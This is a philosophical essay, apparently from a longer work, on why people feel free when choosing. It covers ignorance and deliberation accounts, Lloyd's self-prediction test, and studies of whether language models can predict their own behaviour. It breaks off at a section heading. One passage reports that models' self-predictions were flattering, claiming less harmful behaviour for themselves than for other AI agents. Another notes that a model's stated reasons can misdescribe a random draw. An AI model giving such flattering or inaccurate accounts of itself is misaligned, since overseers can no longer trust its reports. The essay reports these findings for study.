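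*Contra Sam Harris on Free Will*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, accepts most of Harris's facts but not his conclusion about the feeling. It describes what happened when the writer tried the film exercise. Memory supplied some titles, and the writer imagined the effect of choosing each one, compared them and picked one. If none had been good enough, the writer could have gone back to memory for more. The process left "a vivid sense that 'I chose X, but I could have chosen Y'". The essay takes "could have" to mean that the choice would have been different if the reasons or preferences had been different, and admits that nobody could have chosen differently with every atom in the same place.

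On this view, the feeling of choosing is the experience of deliberating. It doesn't matter that the titles came to mind unchosen, because the freedom lies in what one does with them. One reader of the essay similarly says that the unconscious mind proposes ideas and actions and the conscious mind decides which to act on. This also explains why the woman couldn't choose her next thought but could reject a bad idea for a present.

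Harris would say that the listener's comparison of the titles arises in the same way as the titles themselves. She doesn't choose how appealing a title seems to her, and a reason that decides between them just occurs to her too. The essay's best reply is that conscious thinking still affects the choice. If friends warn her that they will laugh if she picks *My Little Pony*, and she thinks about it, she may pick something else. This answers the objection that she only witnesses a decision made elsewhere. It doesn't show that she is the source of her reasons, but the writer doesn't claim that anyone is.

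The essay also discusses another example from Harris's podcast, in which someone chooses orange juice and then spills it because of a muscle spasm. The podcast's narrator suggests that the choice and the spasm are less different than they seem, since nobody creates their own liking for orange juice. The writer answers that a spasm is open-loop, meaning that a signal fires and nothing checks whether the movement serves a goal. Choosing is closed-loop, because the person tests an option against her preferences before acting. If she were told the juice was poisoned, she would choose something else, but telling a leg not to jerk doesn't stop the reflex. She may have been equally unable to foresee the choice and the spasm, so ignorance can't be why only the choice felt like her own doing.

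Several readers thought the whole dispute was about words, and much of it is. Harris and the writer agree about physics and mostly about the brain, but disagree over whether unconscious processes count as part of the person. But they also report different experiences. Harris says the feeling goes away when he attends to how his thoughts arise, while the writer did the same and still had it. Neither report proves much, because Harris has defended his conclusion for years and the writer set out to defend the opposite one. A better test would be to have many people with no stake in the matter rate how free they feel before and after the film exercise.

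### Combining the ingredients

These cases suggest a combined account, on which someone feels free when four things are true of her:

- she knows of at least two options;
- she believes that she would succeed in whichever of them she chose;
- she is still evaluating them;
- she doesn't know which she will choose.

The list is close to Yudkowsky's view in *The Ultimate Source*, which combines not knowing one's decision with having the options marked as reachable. The sneeze and the mood fail the second condition, and the next thought fails the first. The sum fails the first two, because she couldn't make the answer "3,096".

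Suppose the sum is now on a multiple-choice test, with 3,096, 3,196, 3,206 and 3,296 as the possible answers. She can tick any of the four boxes, is working out which to tick, and doesn't yet know which it will be. All four conditions hold, although she is doing the same calculation as before. It seems right that she now has some feeling of freedom, since she could tick a wrong box out of boredom or spite. But the feeling is weak, and she probably thinks the arithmetic has already settled which box she will tick if she does it properly. So the combined account is better at explaining why the boxes seem open to her than at explaining the sense of undeterminedness, which she seems to lack.

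Being persuaded by an argument is another hard case. A reader weighing an argument doesn't know whether she will accept it, and the weighing is her own, but it is doubtful that she could believe whichever conclusion she chose. The combined account therefore predicts that she won't feel free about what she concludes, and Kissel thinks that people do regard their beliefs as things they can't help. Harris, however, says the objection he hears most often is that it is pointless to write books persuading people that they have no free will, and he takes this to show that people think they control what they believe. If he is right, either people wrongly think they can believe at will, or they can feel free about their beliefs without thinking this. But the objection may not show that people think they control their beliefs, because those who raise it may be assuming that without free will no argument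 could affect anyone.

*How would not having free will feel to you?*, a discussion also on LessWrong, contains a more serious difficulty for the ignorance account. One participant thought that being able to predict their own actions with certainty would feel like having no free will, as the account would suggest. Another expected that without free will they would find their own behaviour hard to predict or explain. A third said they had felt a lack of free will for about eight years. They would tell themselves to do something and then wait to see whether they did it, and not knowing what they would do was part of what felt unfree.

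These are a few anecdotes from people who like discussing free will, but the third describes a recognizable problem. The combined account can exclude this case, because the person no longer believed that choosing an action would lead to doing it. A smoker who is trying to quit is a harder case. She knows she can light the cigarette or leave it in the packet, believes she would manage either if she chose to, and is weighing them up without knowing what she will do. All four conditions hold, but she may still feel that the craving will determine what she does, whatever she concludes. To exclude her, the account needs a fifth condition, that she believes her evaluation will settle what she does.

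### Whether the combined account is circular

Each added condition brings the account closer to assuming what it should explain. If the fifth condition meant "she believes that the choice is up to her", the account would explain her feeling that the choice is up to her by her belief that it is. Fernandes made the same kind of objection to the unconstraint account.

Whether the account is circular depends on what people must believe in order to deliberate. According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, philosophers on all sides agree that rational deliberation presupposes a belief in freedom, but they disagree about what that belief contains. Richard Taylor, whose view Kapitan discusses, held that anyone deliberating must take the act to be "up to himself", and that he couldn't do so if he thought it would result from earlier conditions beyond his control. If Taylor is right,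 the condition that the person is still evaluating her options already includes most of the feeling of free will, and the account is circular. Kapitan and Dennett think that deliberation requires only that the options be open as far as the person knows. If they are right, the account isn't circular, but not knowing the outcome is part of deliberating rather than a separate condition.

The second and fifth conditions can be stated without mentioning freedom. The second is that if she chose an option, she would succeed in it, and the fifth is that if her evaluation came out differently, she would act differently. A person could believe both of these about a machine. For example, we can see that a thermostat would turn on the heating if the room were colder without thinking the thermostat is free. Perhaps such beliefs become a feeling that the choice is *hers* simply because they are about her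 own evaluation, which she experiences from the inside. The Blums similarly trace the machine's credit for its decisions to its knowledge that they came from inside itself. This modest explanation will disappoint anyone who thinks that the feeling includes being a cause over and above one's reasons.

### What ignorance still explains

Testing whether ignorance contributes to the feeling of freedom in the combined account would require removing it and leaving everything else in place. This is hard because ignorance and evaluation usually end together. When the diner settles on the pasta, she stops comparing the dishes and learns what she will order at the same moment. If the pizza then seems less open to her, either change could be the reason.

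The Blums would attribute the feeling of freedom to the evaluation, since they think what matters is that further deliberation can change the decision. But "can change" has two meanings. It may mean that the diner would order something else if she found a good enough reason, such as learning from the waiter that the pasta contained nuts. She can know this while being certain that no such reason will turn up, so it doesn't require ignorance. Or it may mean that, for all she knows, more thought will lead her to the pizza. This is outcome ignorance, and if the Blums need it, they disagree with Lloyd mostly about whether ignorance is enough by itself.

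*Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* argues that free will doesn't require unpredictability, using the example of someone who is offered either chocolate ice cream or a painful poke in the eye. You would choose the ice cream every time, but you still deliberated and reached an obvious result. That may be true of *having* free will, but the poke hardly seems open to you. You know that it is on offer and that you would get it if you asked, so knowledge of the options and believed ability don't explain why it seems less open to you than the pizza seems to the diner. Ignorance does explain it, because the diner doesn't yet know that she won't have the pizza, while you already know that you won't have the poke.

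Evaluation might also explain why the poke in the eye doesn't seem open, since you reject it without weighing it. To separate the two explanations, we would need a case in which someone seriously weighs an option while knowing she will turn it down. A woman who is sure she will refuse a job in another city might still read the offer carefully and imagine living there. If accepting it seems as open to her as the pizza seems to the diner, her evaluation explains the openness. If it seems more like the poke in the eye, then not knowing one's choice is still needed to explain why an option feels open.

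## Whether a machine that cannot foresee its output would feel free

If not knowing the outcome were enough to make people feel free, a machine that cannot foresee its own decisions should feel free too. Lloyd comes close to accepting this. In the same paper as his proofs about prediction, he asks which devices are likely to think they have free will and offers a test they can give themselves.

### Lloyd's four questions

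A device taking the test asks itself whether

1. it makes decisions;
2. it makes them by recursive reasoning;
3. it can simulate, at least in part, its own behaviour and that of other deciders;
4. it can predict its own decisions beforehand.

Lloyd uses "recursive reasoning" to mean any process that a computer could in principle simulate, which on his assumptions includes whatever happens in a brain. A device that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. Lloyd thinks that a device that answers yes to all four is lying. This claim is too strong, because his theorem shows only that such a device must sometimes fail to predict itself, and one that nearly always succeeds could answer yes without lying.

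A thermostat is a decider, since it takes in the temperature and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. But it has only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", so it cannot do computations in general, and it has no way of modelling itself. Lloyd concludes that it does not regard itself as free, even though it cannot predict its own decisions, because it is too simple to do anything except respond to the temperature. So even for Lloyd, a device that cannot foresee its decisions will regard itself as free only if it can also consider what it will decide.

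According to Lloyd, the operating system of a computer or phone, such as Windows or Android, seems to meet all the criteria. It decides which programs run, when to interrupt them and how much memory each one gets. Given enough memory, it can carry out any computation. It also has to reserve memory and processing time for itself, which Lloyd counts as self-reference. He imagines an interview in which an operating system claims to be in charge and explains that it cannot know its decisions until it has run the algorithms that produce them. When the interviewer asks whether it decides of its own free will, it crashes. Lloyd says the operating systems of the time couldn't hold such a conversation only because nobody had programmed them to.

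### Ignorance, belief and experience

A machine might be unable to predict its output, be disposed to say that it is free, or experience freedom, but these need not occur together. A program that calculates the digits of pi has no information about the next digit until it has calculated it, but it makes no claims about freedom. Lloyd describes a simple automaton wired to answer "Yes Yes Yes No" to any four questions, and remarks that we needn't believe it. A person who has lost the power of speech can still feel free when choosing her lunch.

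Lloyd's fourth question concerns prediction, but he proposes the test as a whole as a way for a decider to check whether it believes itself to be free. The test doesn't address experience, and Lloyd says that passing it does not imply consciousness, because an operating system needs only enough self-reference to give itself the resources it requires.

Ignorance accounts, however, aim to explain an experience. If an operating system meets Lloyd's conditions but experiences nothing, the conditions are not sufficient for the feeling of free will. Lloyd could fairly answer that they explain why a *conscious* decider feels free, not what makes it conscious. But then nobody can test the explanation on a machine without first knowing whether the machine is conscious. The Blums' Conscious Turing Machine doesn't solve this problem, because it would feel free only if their theory of consciousness were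 correct.

It is also unclear why not knowing its decisions in advance would lead the operating system to believe that it is free. People doing a long multiplication don't know the product in advance, but they don't think it is up to them.

### Random output and represented options

Unlike Lloyd's operating systems, language models can hold the conversation he imagined. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. A lower temperature setting makes the draw favour the likeliest tokens more strongly.

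A language model can therefore give different answers to the same question. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this variation doesn't amount to choice, because it comes from a random draw, without weighing alternatives or committing to one. Lloyd makes a similar point about people, who tend to flip a coin when they can't decide, so that the coin determines what they do. The draw takes the probabilities as given and doesn't take into account what would follow from each token. If a language model compares options, it must do so in the calculations that produce the probabilities or in the text it has already written.

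A random draw is easy to mistake for an earlier choice. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a game in which a model has to choose a number and reveal it later. Suppose many games run word for word the same until the player asks for the number, and the model answers 7 in some and 4 in others. Its internal state was the same in every game until it answered, so the difference arose in the random draw, though it may look as if the model had a different number in mind each time. If the model then explains why it chose 7, no reason it gives can be what made this game end differently from the others.

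Language models sometimes represent a word well before they write it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". When they suppressed the internal features associated with that word, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. A representation of the rhyming word therefore seems to have guided the writing, but the experiment doesn't show that the model compared the two words and treated both as available.

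*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that to count as planning, a model's internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word and to write a context that the word fits. Reading the word off the model's internal state is not enough, since one could do that with a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and plans nothing. The foresight also seems to be short. When *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict coming tokens from the internal states of models as they reasoned, the five best guesses included the right token more than half the time only for the next two steps.

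Keshet applies the same argument, less convincingly, to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may produce several candidate answers before settling on one. A model that writes down three plans, works out where each would lead and picks the best has represented its options in much the same sense as McCarthy's tic-tac-toe program that compares moves. Keshet answers that such a model doesn't recognize reasons *as* reasons, because its words mean something only to the people who read them, like the "22°C" on a thermometer. But this objection is about meaning and would apply equally to a machine that never drew anything at random.

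### Whether language models can predict themselves

Researchers can put Lloyd's fourth question to language models and check the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early experiment in which Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, which suggested that the first model had information about itself that its behaviour did not reveal.

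Larger studies have been less encouraging. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on nine evaluations of behaviour. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, for each of many academic subjects. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between prediction and behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. They also tried predictions that had nothing to do with the model's knowledge of itself:

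| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models shown the same questions, each asked about itself | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

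Asking a model about itself was thus no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and worse than asking other models about themselves. The largest models did no better. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering, since models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to predict the records, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. MacKay's scientist faced the same difficulty, because a brain changes when its owner reads a description of it.

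In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested whether language models can predict specific facts about their own answers, such as whether a given change to a prompt would change them. In one case they inserted a misleading statement into a simple arithmetic problem. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 instead of 623 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten, but both had predicted that their answers would stay the same. Over nine tasks, the best of 18 models scored 0.147, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a rule that ignores the details of each question. Training improved the scores of several smaller models, but did not make them consistently better at predicting themselves than at predicting each other.

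Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Me, Myself, and π* that, across all their tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In one task, a model had to predict a specified word among the first ten of an answer it would write, without reasoning first. Scores ranged from 38% to 60% across ten models. In another, a model read an ethical dilemma with two possible actions and predicted which it would favour after thinking it through. The researchers compared these predictions with the model's choices in ten attempts with full reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its choices after reasoning than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were.

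These findings may not conflict. Naphade and colleagues asked about the response to one prompt, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model does something across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the calculation which produces a response may contain information about that response, but no single calculation contains the rate across situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models. He attributes this to the concepts each model has learned and doesn't think it shows that models are aware of their own processing.

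Language models often fail to foresee their output, though probably not always, so they have something like outcome ignorance. None of these experiments can show whether anything feels open to them as a result.

### When a model says that it feels free

A language model's statement that it feels free is weak evidence that it does. Language models learn to write from enormous amounts of human text, which includes many descriptions of what it is like to hesitate and to choose. We should therefore expect a model to write "I feel that I could do either" whether or not it feels anything.

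Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a company can use the same methods to make a model sound conscious or to stop it from doing so, so a model's statements about itself are mainly evidence of how it was trained. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) ranks 115 models by how often they deny having consciousness or preferences, and attributes the denials to training. A model's statement that it doesn't feel free is therefore weak evidence too. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-32b gave an average score of 0.97 out of 1 to statements that humans are sentient, and 0.12 to similar statements about itself.

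*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) argues that some of the models' claims of experience are more than role-play. Models made these claims much more often when researchers suppressed the internal features that role-play would be expected to rely on, and almost never when prompted with ideas about consciousness. These results are a reason to doubt that the models were only role-playing, but not yet a reason to think the claims were true, because a model could sincerely repeat what it had learned from people.

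A report should count as evidence only if the state it describes helped cause it. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan propose this standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) and apply it to a model's reports of its sampling temperature. When they asked a Gemini model for its temperature, it usually denied having one and sometimes took the question to be about body heat. It did better when it wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

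Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this standard is too weak. A patient who reads a thermometer that someone used on him while he slept learns about his own state, but not by introspection. Song and colleagues count a report as introspective only if it is more reliable than what an outsider could work out with the same amount of computation or less. They asked four models for "factual" or "crazy" sentences at various sampling temperatures, and the models nearly always judged their temperature to be low after a factual sentence and high after a crazy one, whatever it really was. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models did.

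A language model could also take Lloyd's test, and it might well answer "Yes Yes Yes No". But its training text may have included Lloyd's paper or discussions of it, so its answers could be as empty as those of the automaton that someone wired to give them.

### Free will by a functional standard

List thinks that AI systems could *have* free will, and sets three conditions for it. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts on something like beliefs and goals. It must have alternative courses of action. And its beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does, as when a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes, and wouldn't have raised it otherwise. To test whether a system meets these conditions, List looks for the best explanation of its behaviour. Treating a thermostat as an agent adds nothing to a mechanical explanation, so he denies that it has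 free will. But if people cannot in practice explain an AI system except by its goals and its picture of the situation, they have good reason to ascribe free will to it. List doesn't claim that any current system qualifies.

List doesn't think a system has to be unpredictable to have free will. He prefers non-alcoholic drinks and always orders one at restaurants, so friends who know this can predict his order, but he still faces a choice. He also doesn't think it matters that many AI systems act only when prompted, since an agent can be dormant between choices, like a hibernating animal.

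Keshet sets a higher standard for free will, requiring a system to regard its actions as its own and to have thoughts that mean something to the system itself. The disagreement is partly about what "free will" should cover, and a compatibilist who cares mainly about explaining behaviour will find List's standard more useful.

On List's view, consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, would have free will without feeling free. A passive being might have experiences, and even the illusion of choosing, but control nothing. Whether a system meets List's three conditions depends on how well they explain its behaviour, and they would explain it equally well whether or not the system felt anything while it chose.

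## Whether one can know a choice in advance and still feel free

Under Lloyd's test, a decider is likely to think itself free only if it cannot predict its own decisions. But people often know what they are about to choose, and many would say they still feel free. Whether these people are counterexamples to the ignorance account depends on how they know what they will choose.

### Predicting a choice and deciding on it

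Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast whose landlady asks him each morning whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He answers the first question by considering whether he would like toast. His answer is an order, and once he has said yes, he knows he will have toast because he has decided to. This is *knowledge by decision*. To answer the second question he needs self-prediction. He might reason that he usually wakes up hungry, and the landlady could make the same forecast. He turns out to be bad at this, and after a week she asks sarcastically whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. The second question is now odd, because the natural way for him to answer it is to decide whether to have toast.

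Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart drew much the same distinction in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958). They held that a person can be certain of her own future action either because she has inductive evidence, which others could also use, or because she has decided, in which case her certainty rests on her reasons for acting. They added that if she is certain only because of inductive evidence, she implies that the action will be to some degree involuntary. For example, a woman who has cancelled every dental appointment for ten years might be sure that she will cancel the next one. If her only ground is that record, she is talking about cancelling much as she would talk about a coming sneeze. If she is sure because she doesn't intend to go, Hampshire and Hart would say that she has already decided.

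A defender of the ignorance account can use this distinction against the easiest counterexamples. A diner who has just decided what to order knows what she is going to eat and feels free, but she knows it because she has finished choosing. The account concerns how things seemed to her before she decided. A better counterexample would be someone who knows what she will choose while she is still choosing.

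### Four hard cases

The Friday regular, who has ordered the same pasta for ten years, may have settled on a policy years ago and never reopened the question, in which case she knows her order because she has already decided it. Or she may read the whole menu every Friday and end up with the pasta, as Lloyd did with his chile rellenos, in which case she is only predicting her order and knows she could be wrong. In neither case is she both certain of her order and still choosing it. If we stipulate that she has no doubt at all and is seriously weighing the pizza, it becomes hard to say what her weighing consists of.

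She will probably still say that she *could* have the pizza. If she means that the waiter would bring it if she asked, she is right, and she can believe this while being certain that she won't ask. So one part of what people mean by "I could do either" is compatible with being certain what they will choose. Ignorance would have to explain another part, the impression that she might really ask.

Martin Luther is an example of someone who lost the impression that his alternatives were open. In April 1521 an imperial assembly at Worms told him to retract his writings, and after a day to think he refused. Historians doubt that he said "Here I stand; I can do no other", which comes from an early printed version of the speech, but people do say such things sincerely. They don't usually mean that they would fail if they tried, since Luther could have retracted just by saying so. Kapitan (1986),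 in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, points out that people often say they cannot do one thing because they have already decided to do another. On this reading, Luther's words express knowledge by decision. They fit the ignorance account well, because recanting no longer seemed open to him once he knew that he wouldn't do it. But he still treated the refusal as his own, and ignorance of the outcome can't explain that, because he already knew what he would do.

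René Descartes thought that a person in this position has more freedom than someone who is undecided. In the Fourth Meditation (1641) he wrote that the more strongly he inclines toward one side because he clearly sees that it is true and good, the more freely he chooses it. He calls indifference, which he feels when no reason pushes him one way rather than the other, "the lowest grade of freedom" and says it shows only a defect in his knowledge. His example is his conclusion that he exists. He could not help judging this to be true, yet no external force compelled him, and his judgment was all the more free because he wasn't indifferent. He adds that if he always saw clearly what was true and good, he would never have to deliberate, and he would still be wholly free.

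Descartes thus agrees that full knowledge would leave nothing to deliberate about, but denies that freedom needs deliberation. His claim is about what freedom is, but he relies on his own experience, and he describes the sense that a judgment comes from oneself. His claim is compatible with the view that not knowing the outcome explains why several options seem open, but it conflicts with the stronger view that people feel free *because* they don't know the outcome. In a letter that scholars usually date to 1645, Descartes allowed that we can always hold back from a clearly known good if we think it good to prove our freedom this way. Someone who does this behaves like the diner who defies every prediction, except that she acts against her own best reasons.

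The fourth case is fictional. In Ted Chiang's short story "What's Expected of Us" (2005), a device called the Predictor has a button and a green light, and the light flashes one second before its owner presses the button. People try to fool it by waiting for the flash and then not pressing, or by pressing when there has been no flash, but they always fail. About a third of those who play with it lose the will to do anything and have to be hospitalized because they will not feed themselves.

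The story is evidence only of what its writer, and the readers who find him convincing, would expect. The device's owners also learn two things at once: what they are about to do, and that every attempt to do otherwise fails. The second discovery alone could destroy the feeling of freedom, because it undermines their belief that their decisions make a difference. A better test would be a device whose forecast the owner doesn't want to resist. Suppose a light comes on beside the pasta while a diner is reading the menu. She knows the light is never wrong, and she was hoping to have the pasta. It isn't clear that she would feel any less free in ordering it, or that the pizza would still seem open to her.

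### Kapitan's hiker

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether someone in her position can deliberate at all. Kapitan starts from a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. When a companion questions him, the hiker says that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, that he can't yet tell which he will take, and that as far as he can tell the matter is entirely up to him. From these answers Kapitan derives two conditions for an option to seem open to someone:

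- she takes it that she would do it if, and only if, she chose to;
- she takes it that nothing she believes settles whether she will do it.

The second condition is needed for cases like Nadia's. At an ice cream shop, she accepts that she would get chocolate if she chose it. But chocolate gives her a rash, and she believes this will cause her not to choose it, so she doesn't consider it an open alternative.

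Kapitan argues that deliberating doesn't require actual ignorance of what one will do, and gives the example of a forgetful man called Hawkins. At ten in the morning, Hawkins decides to take his son bowling at three, believes that he will, and asks his secretary to remind him at 2:45. At 2:44, preoccupied with business, he starts to deliberate about whether to play golf or go bowling at three. He has not abandoned his decision, since he readily accepts the reminder when it comes. So he deliberates about something that he has already decided and, in a sense, already knows. Kapitan concludes that a deliberator need only *take himself* not to believe yet that he will do one thing or the other. Lloyd may have been in the same state at Josie's.

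Kapitan wants to show that determinists can deliberate without contradicting themselves. Suppose an astrologer has convinced Nadia that the stars have already ruled out one of the remaining 32 ice cream flavours, without saying which. If deliberating required assuming that every option was undetermined, she could not deliberate and would have to go without. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, since Nadia is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get ice cream only by choosing a flavour. He admits that people's intuitions about this may conflict and that perhaps only experimental psychology can settle the matter.

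### Levi's bet

Isaac Levi held that someone who is deliberating should not even have a *probability* for each of her options. His slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction, and he defended it in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) with an argument about bets. Suppose that pasta is worth 6 to the diner and pizza is worth 4. A friend offers her a bet that costs 9 and pays 10 if she orders the pasta. She now has four options:

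| | Takes the bet | Declines the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Orders pasta | 6 + 10 − 9 = 7 | 6 |
| Orders pizza | 4 − 9 = −5 | 4 |

Her best plan is to take the bet and order the pasta. This would still be true if the bet cost 9.99, and it stops being true only when the price reaches 10. Levi's argument then runs as follows:

1. The diner is choosing between pasta and pizza, and prefers pasta.
2. Suppose that she has a probability for ordering each, and that it equals her fair betting rate, which is the highest price she would pay for a bet divided by what the bet pays.
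3. She would pay up to 10 for a bet that pays 10 if she orders pasta, so her rate for pasta is 1.
4. She is therefore certain that she will order the pasta.
5. An option is available to someone only if it is a serious possibility for her, so the pizza is not available.
6. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the only options available to a chooser are the ones that rationality permits, and principles of rational choice never have anything to rule out.

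Levi finds this result unacceptable and gives up the supposition in step 2. He says that the argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates. A deliberating person could have probabilities of some other kind for her options, but in his view they would be useless to her. He accepts that she can be certain she will choose one or another of her options.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects equating probabilities with bets. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake. A bet is a poor measure of how likely something is when placing the bet affects whether it happens, as with a bet on one's own choice. If the diner's friend offered her a bet that cost 7 and paid 10 for ordering the *pizza*, then pizza with the bet would be worth 7 and she would switch. Levi could keep the payouts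 too small to tempt her, but the bets would then show only which dish she prefers. Fernandes makes a similar criticism and concludes that deliberators can have probabilities for their choices, even if bets can't measure them.

Hájek also thinks people plainly do have such probabilities. If someone is weighing job offers from two universities and hears that one has raised its salary by $10,000, she will naturally think she is more likely to go there, even though she hasn't finished deliberating. She also has evidence nobody else has, such as a slight inclination toward one of the offers. This supports the modest ignorance account, on which Tamsin can think she will probably go to bed.

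The case of someone who is certain of her choice is harder. Hájek objects to step 5 that a person who is certain she will choose red wine is still able to choose white. In his view, she may also go on deliberating to check her reasoning. Kapitan, by contrast, says that a hiker who has decided to go left may still think about the advantages of going right, but is no longer deliberating about *whether* to go left unless his thoughts make him doubt the decision. Hájek is right that the wine drinker is able to choose white. But the feeling of free will depends on whether white seems open to her, and on Kapitan's analysis, being able to choose it isn't enough to make it seem open.

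Liu and Price defend a restricted version of Levi's slogan. They compare deliberation to an airport arrivals board that shows no time while its flaps are spinning. They also imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it and is now considering new evidence. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% sure, because her opinion is suspended until she has finished. They think opinions about one's own choices are suspended for a deeper reason, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. A person making up her mind treats the question of what she *will* do as the question of what *to* do, so she looks at the merits of the options and not at evidence about herself. Liu and Price allow that she may remember an old forecast, or carry a phone that makes one, and they think much of the dispute is about how to use words such as "deliberation".

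Katia Vavova also criticizes Hájek. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (Vavova, 2016), she agrees that some of the arguments he attacks are bad, but argues that he never considers the most plausible version of the view or the best argument for it.

### Velleman's beliefs that make themselves true

Levi and Kapitan agree that if the diner were certain she would choose the pasta, and had this in mind, she could not also regard the pizza as open. Velleman disagrees because he thinks ignorance is not what makes people feel free. According to Holton in *Free Will XV*, Velleman thinks an intention is a person's belief that she will do something because she has that very belief.

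Fernandes applies Velleman's view to Tamsin, who is drawn both to bed and to her book. Velleman thinks that people have a standing, perhaps unconscious, desire to know what they are doing, which inclines them to do what they expect to do. This extra inclination could tip the balance, so Tamsin would stay up if she came to believe she would, and go to bed if she came to believe that instead. She knows this about herself, so she knows that she would be right whichever she believed. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom, and thinks that people mistake it for a future that is actually open.

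Tamsin can feel free however much she knows about what she will do. Velleman adapts an example from Anscombe about a doctor who knows exactly where a nurse will take a patient. Part of the doctor's evidence is that the nurse takes patients wherever the doctor says. All his evidence together may prove that the patient is going to surgery, but that part alone shows that if he said "X-ray" instead, he would be right about that too. He is therefore free to contradict what he knows. Tamsin is in the same position even if she has conclusive evidence that she will go to bed.

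This freedom has limits. If she believes that someone has glued her to the armchair, or that she has almost no desire to go to bed, she may doubt that expecting to go to bed would get her there. In that case she has no epistemic freedom to go to bed. James Joyce and Ismael hold a related view, on which the belief is the decision rather than its cause, just as saying "I promise" is making a promise.

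### Fernandes's objections and a possible reply

The philosopher Huw Price has treated the unconstraint account and the ignorance account as two ways of expressing one idea. Fernandes thinks that they are incompatible and that the unconstraint account fails.

Her first objection is that, on Velleman's account, people would have the same freedom over beliefs they simply pick up from others. Suppose Tamsin's partner says she will go to bed, and she believes him. Her belief makes her more inclined to go to bed, and without it she would have stayed up. The belief therefore makes itself true, and a different one, such as a belief that she will take a bath, might do the same. So on Velleman's account she should feel free about *believing* either one, although she is only taking her partner's word.

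Fernandes also denies that people have the license that Velleman describes. Tamsin's young son Carlo has noticed that he always gets whatever present he expects from Santa, within reason. In fact his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he came to believe that he would get a toy bear, the belief would be true, and he would then have good grounds for it. But before he believes it, he has no reason to expect a bear rather than something else, so he isn't justified in forming the belief. Learning that his mother buys what he expects wouldn't change that. Likewise, Tamsin would be justified in believing that she will go to bed once she believed it, but this doesn't justify her in forming the belief.

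She argues that the unconstraint account assumes the apparent freedom it is meant to explain, using the example of a man called Raamy. He is so stubborn about doing what he expects to do that if he believed he would swim into a certain river, he would. The river is full of crocodiles, and he knows he is too afraid of them to form that belief, so swimming doesn't seem open to him. To get this case right, the account has to add that a person must also seem able to form either belief. But if intentions are beliefs, this is nearly the same as saying that the person seems able to choose either option.

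A defender of Velleman could try to answer the objection about justification with an argument from Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*. Antill agrees that when either of two beliefs would turn out true, that fact gives a person no reason to hold one over the other. But he thinks that when a belief would make itself true, facts that show the outcome to be good can support it much as evidence would, because the believer is deciding what will be true rather than discovering it. A hungry child whose parent will feed her if she expects it ought to believe that she will be fed, because food would be good for her. On this view, Tamsin's need for sleep could justify her belief that she will go to bed.

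This may rescue the idea that intentions are justified beliefs, but I don't think it rescues Velleman's explanation of the feeling. He said both options seem open to Tamsin because she is entitled to believe she will do either. On Antill's view, she should believe she will do whichever would be better, so if she needs the sleep, she isn't entitled to believe that she will stay up.

Fernandes considers the ignorance account more promising because it needs no such license and appeals only to what the chooser doesn't yet believe, but she doesn't claim to have proved it. In *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, Fernandes (2016) adds a second requirement. A person's beliefs must not settle how she will decide, and she must also be able to conclude from her decision what she will do. Owners of Chiang's Predictor meet neither requirement, because they know from the flash what is coming and have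 learned that they can't predict what their fingers will do from a decision to do otherwise.

### What each view predicts about someone who is certain

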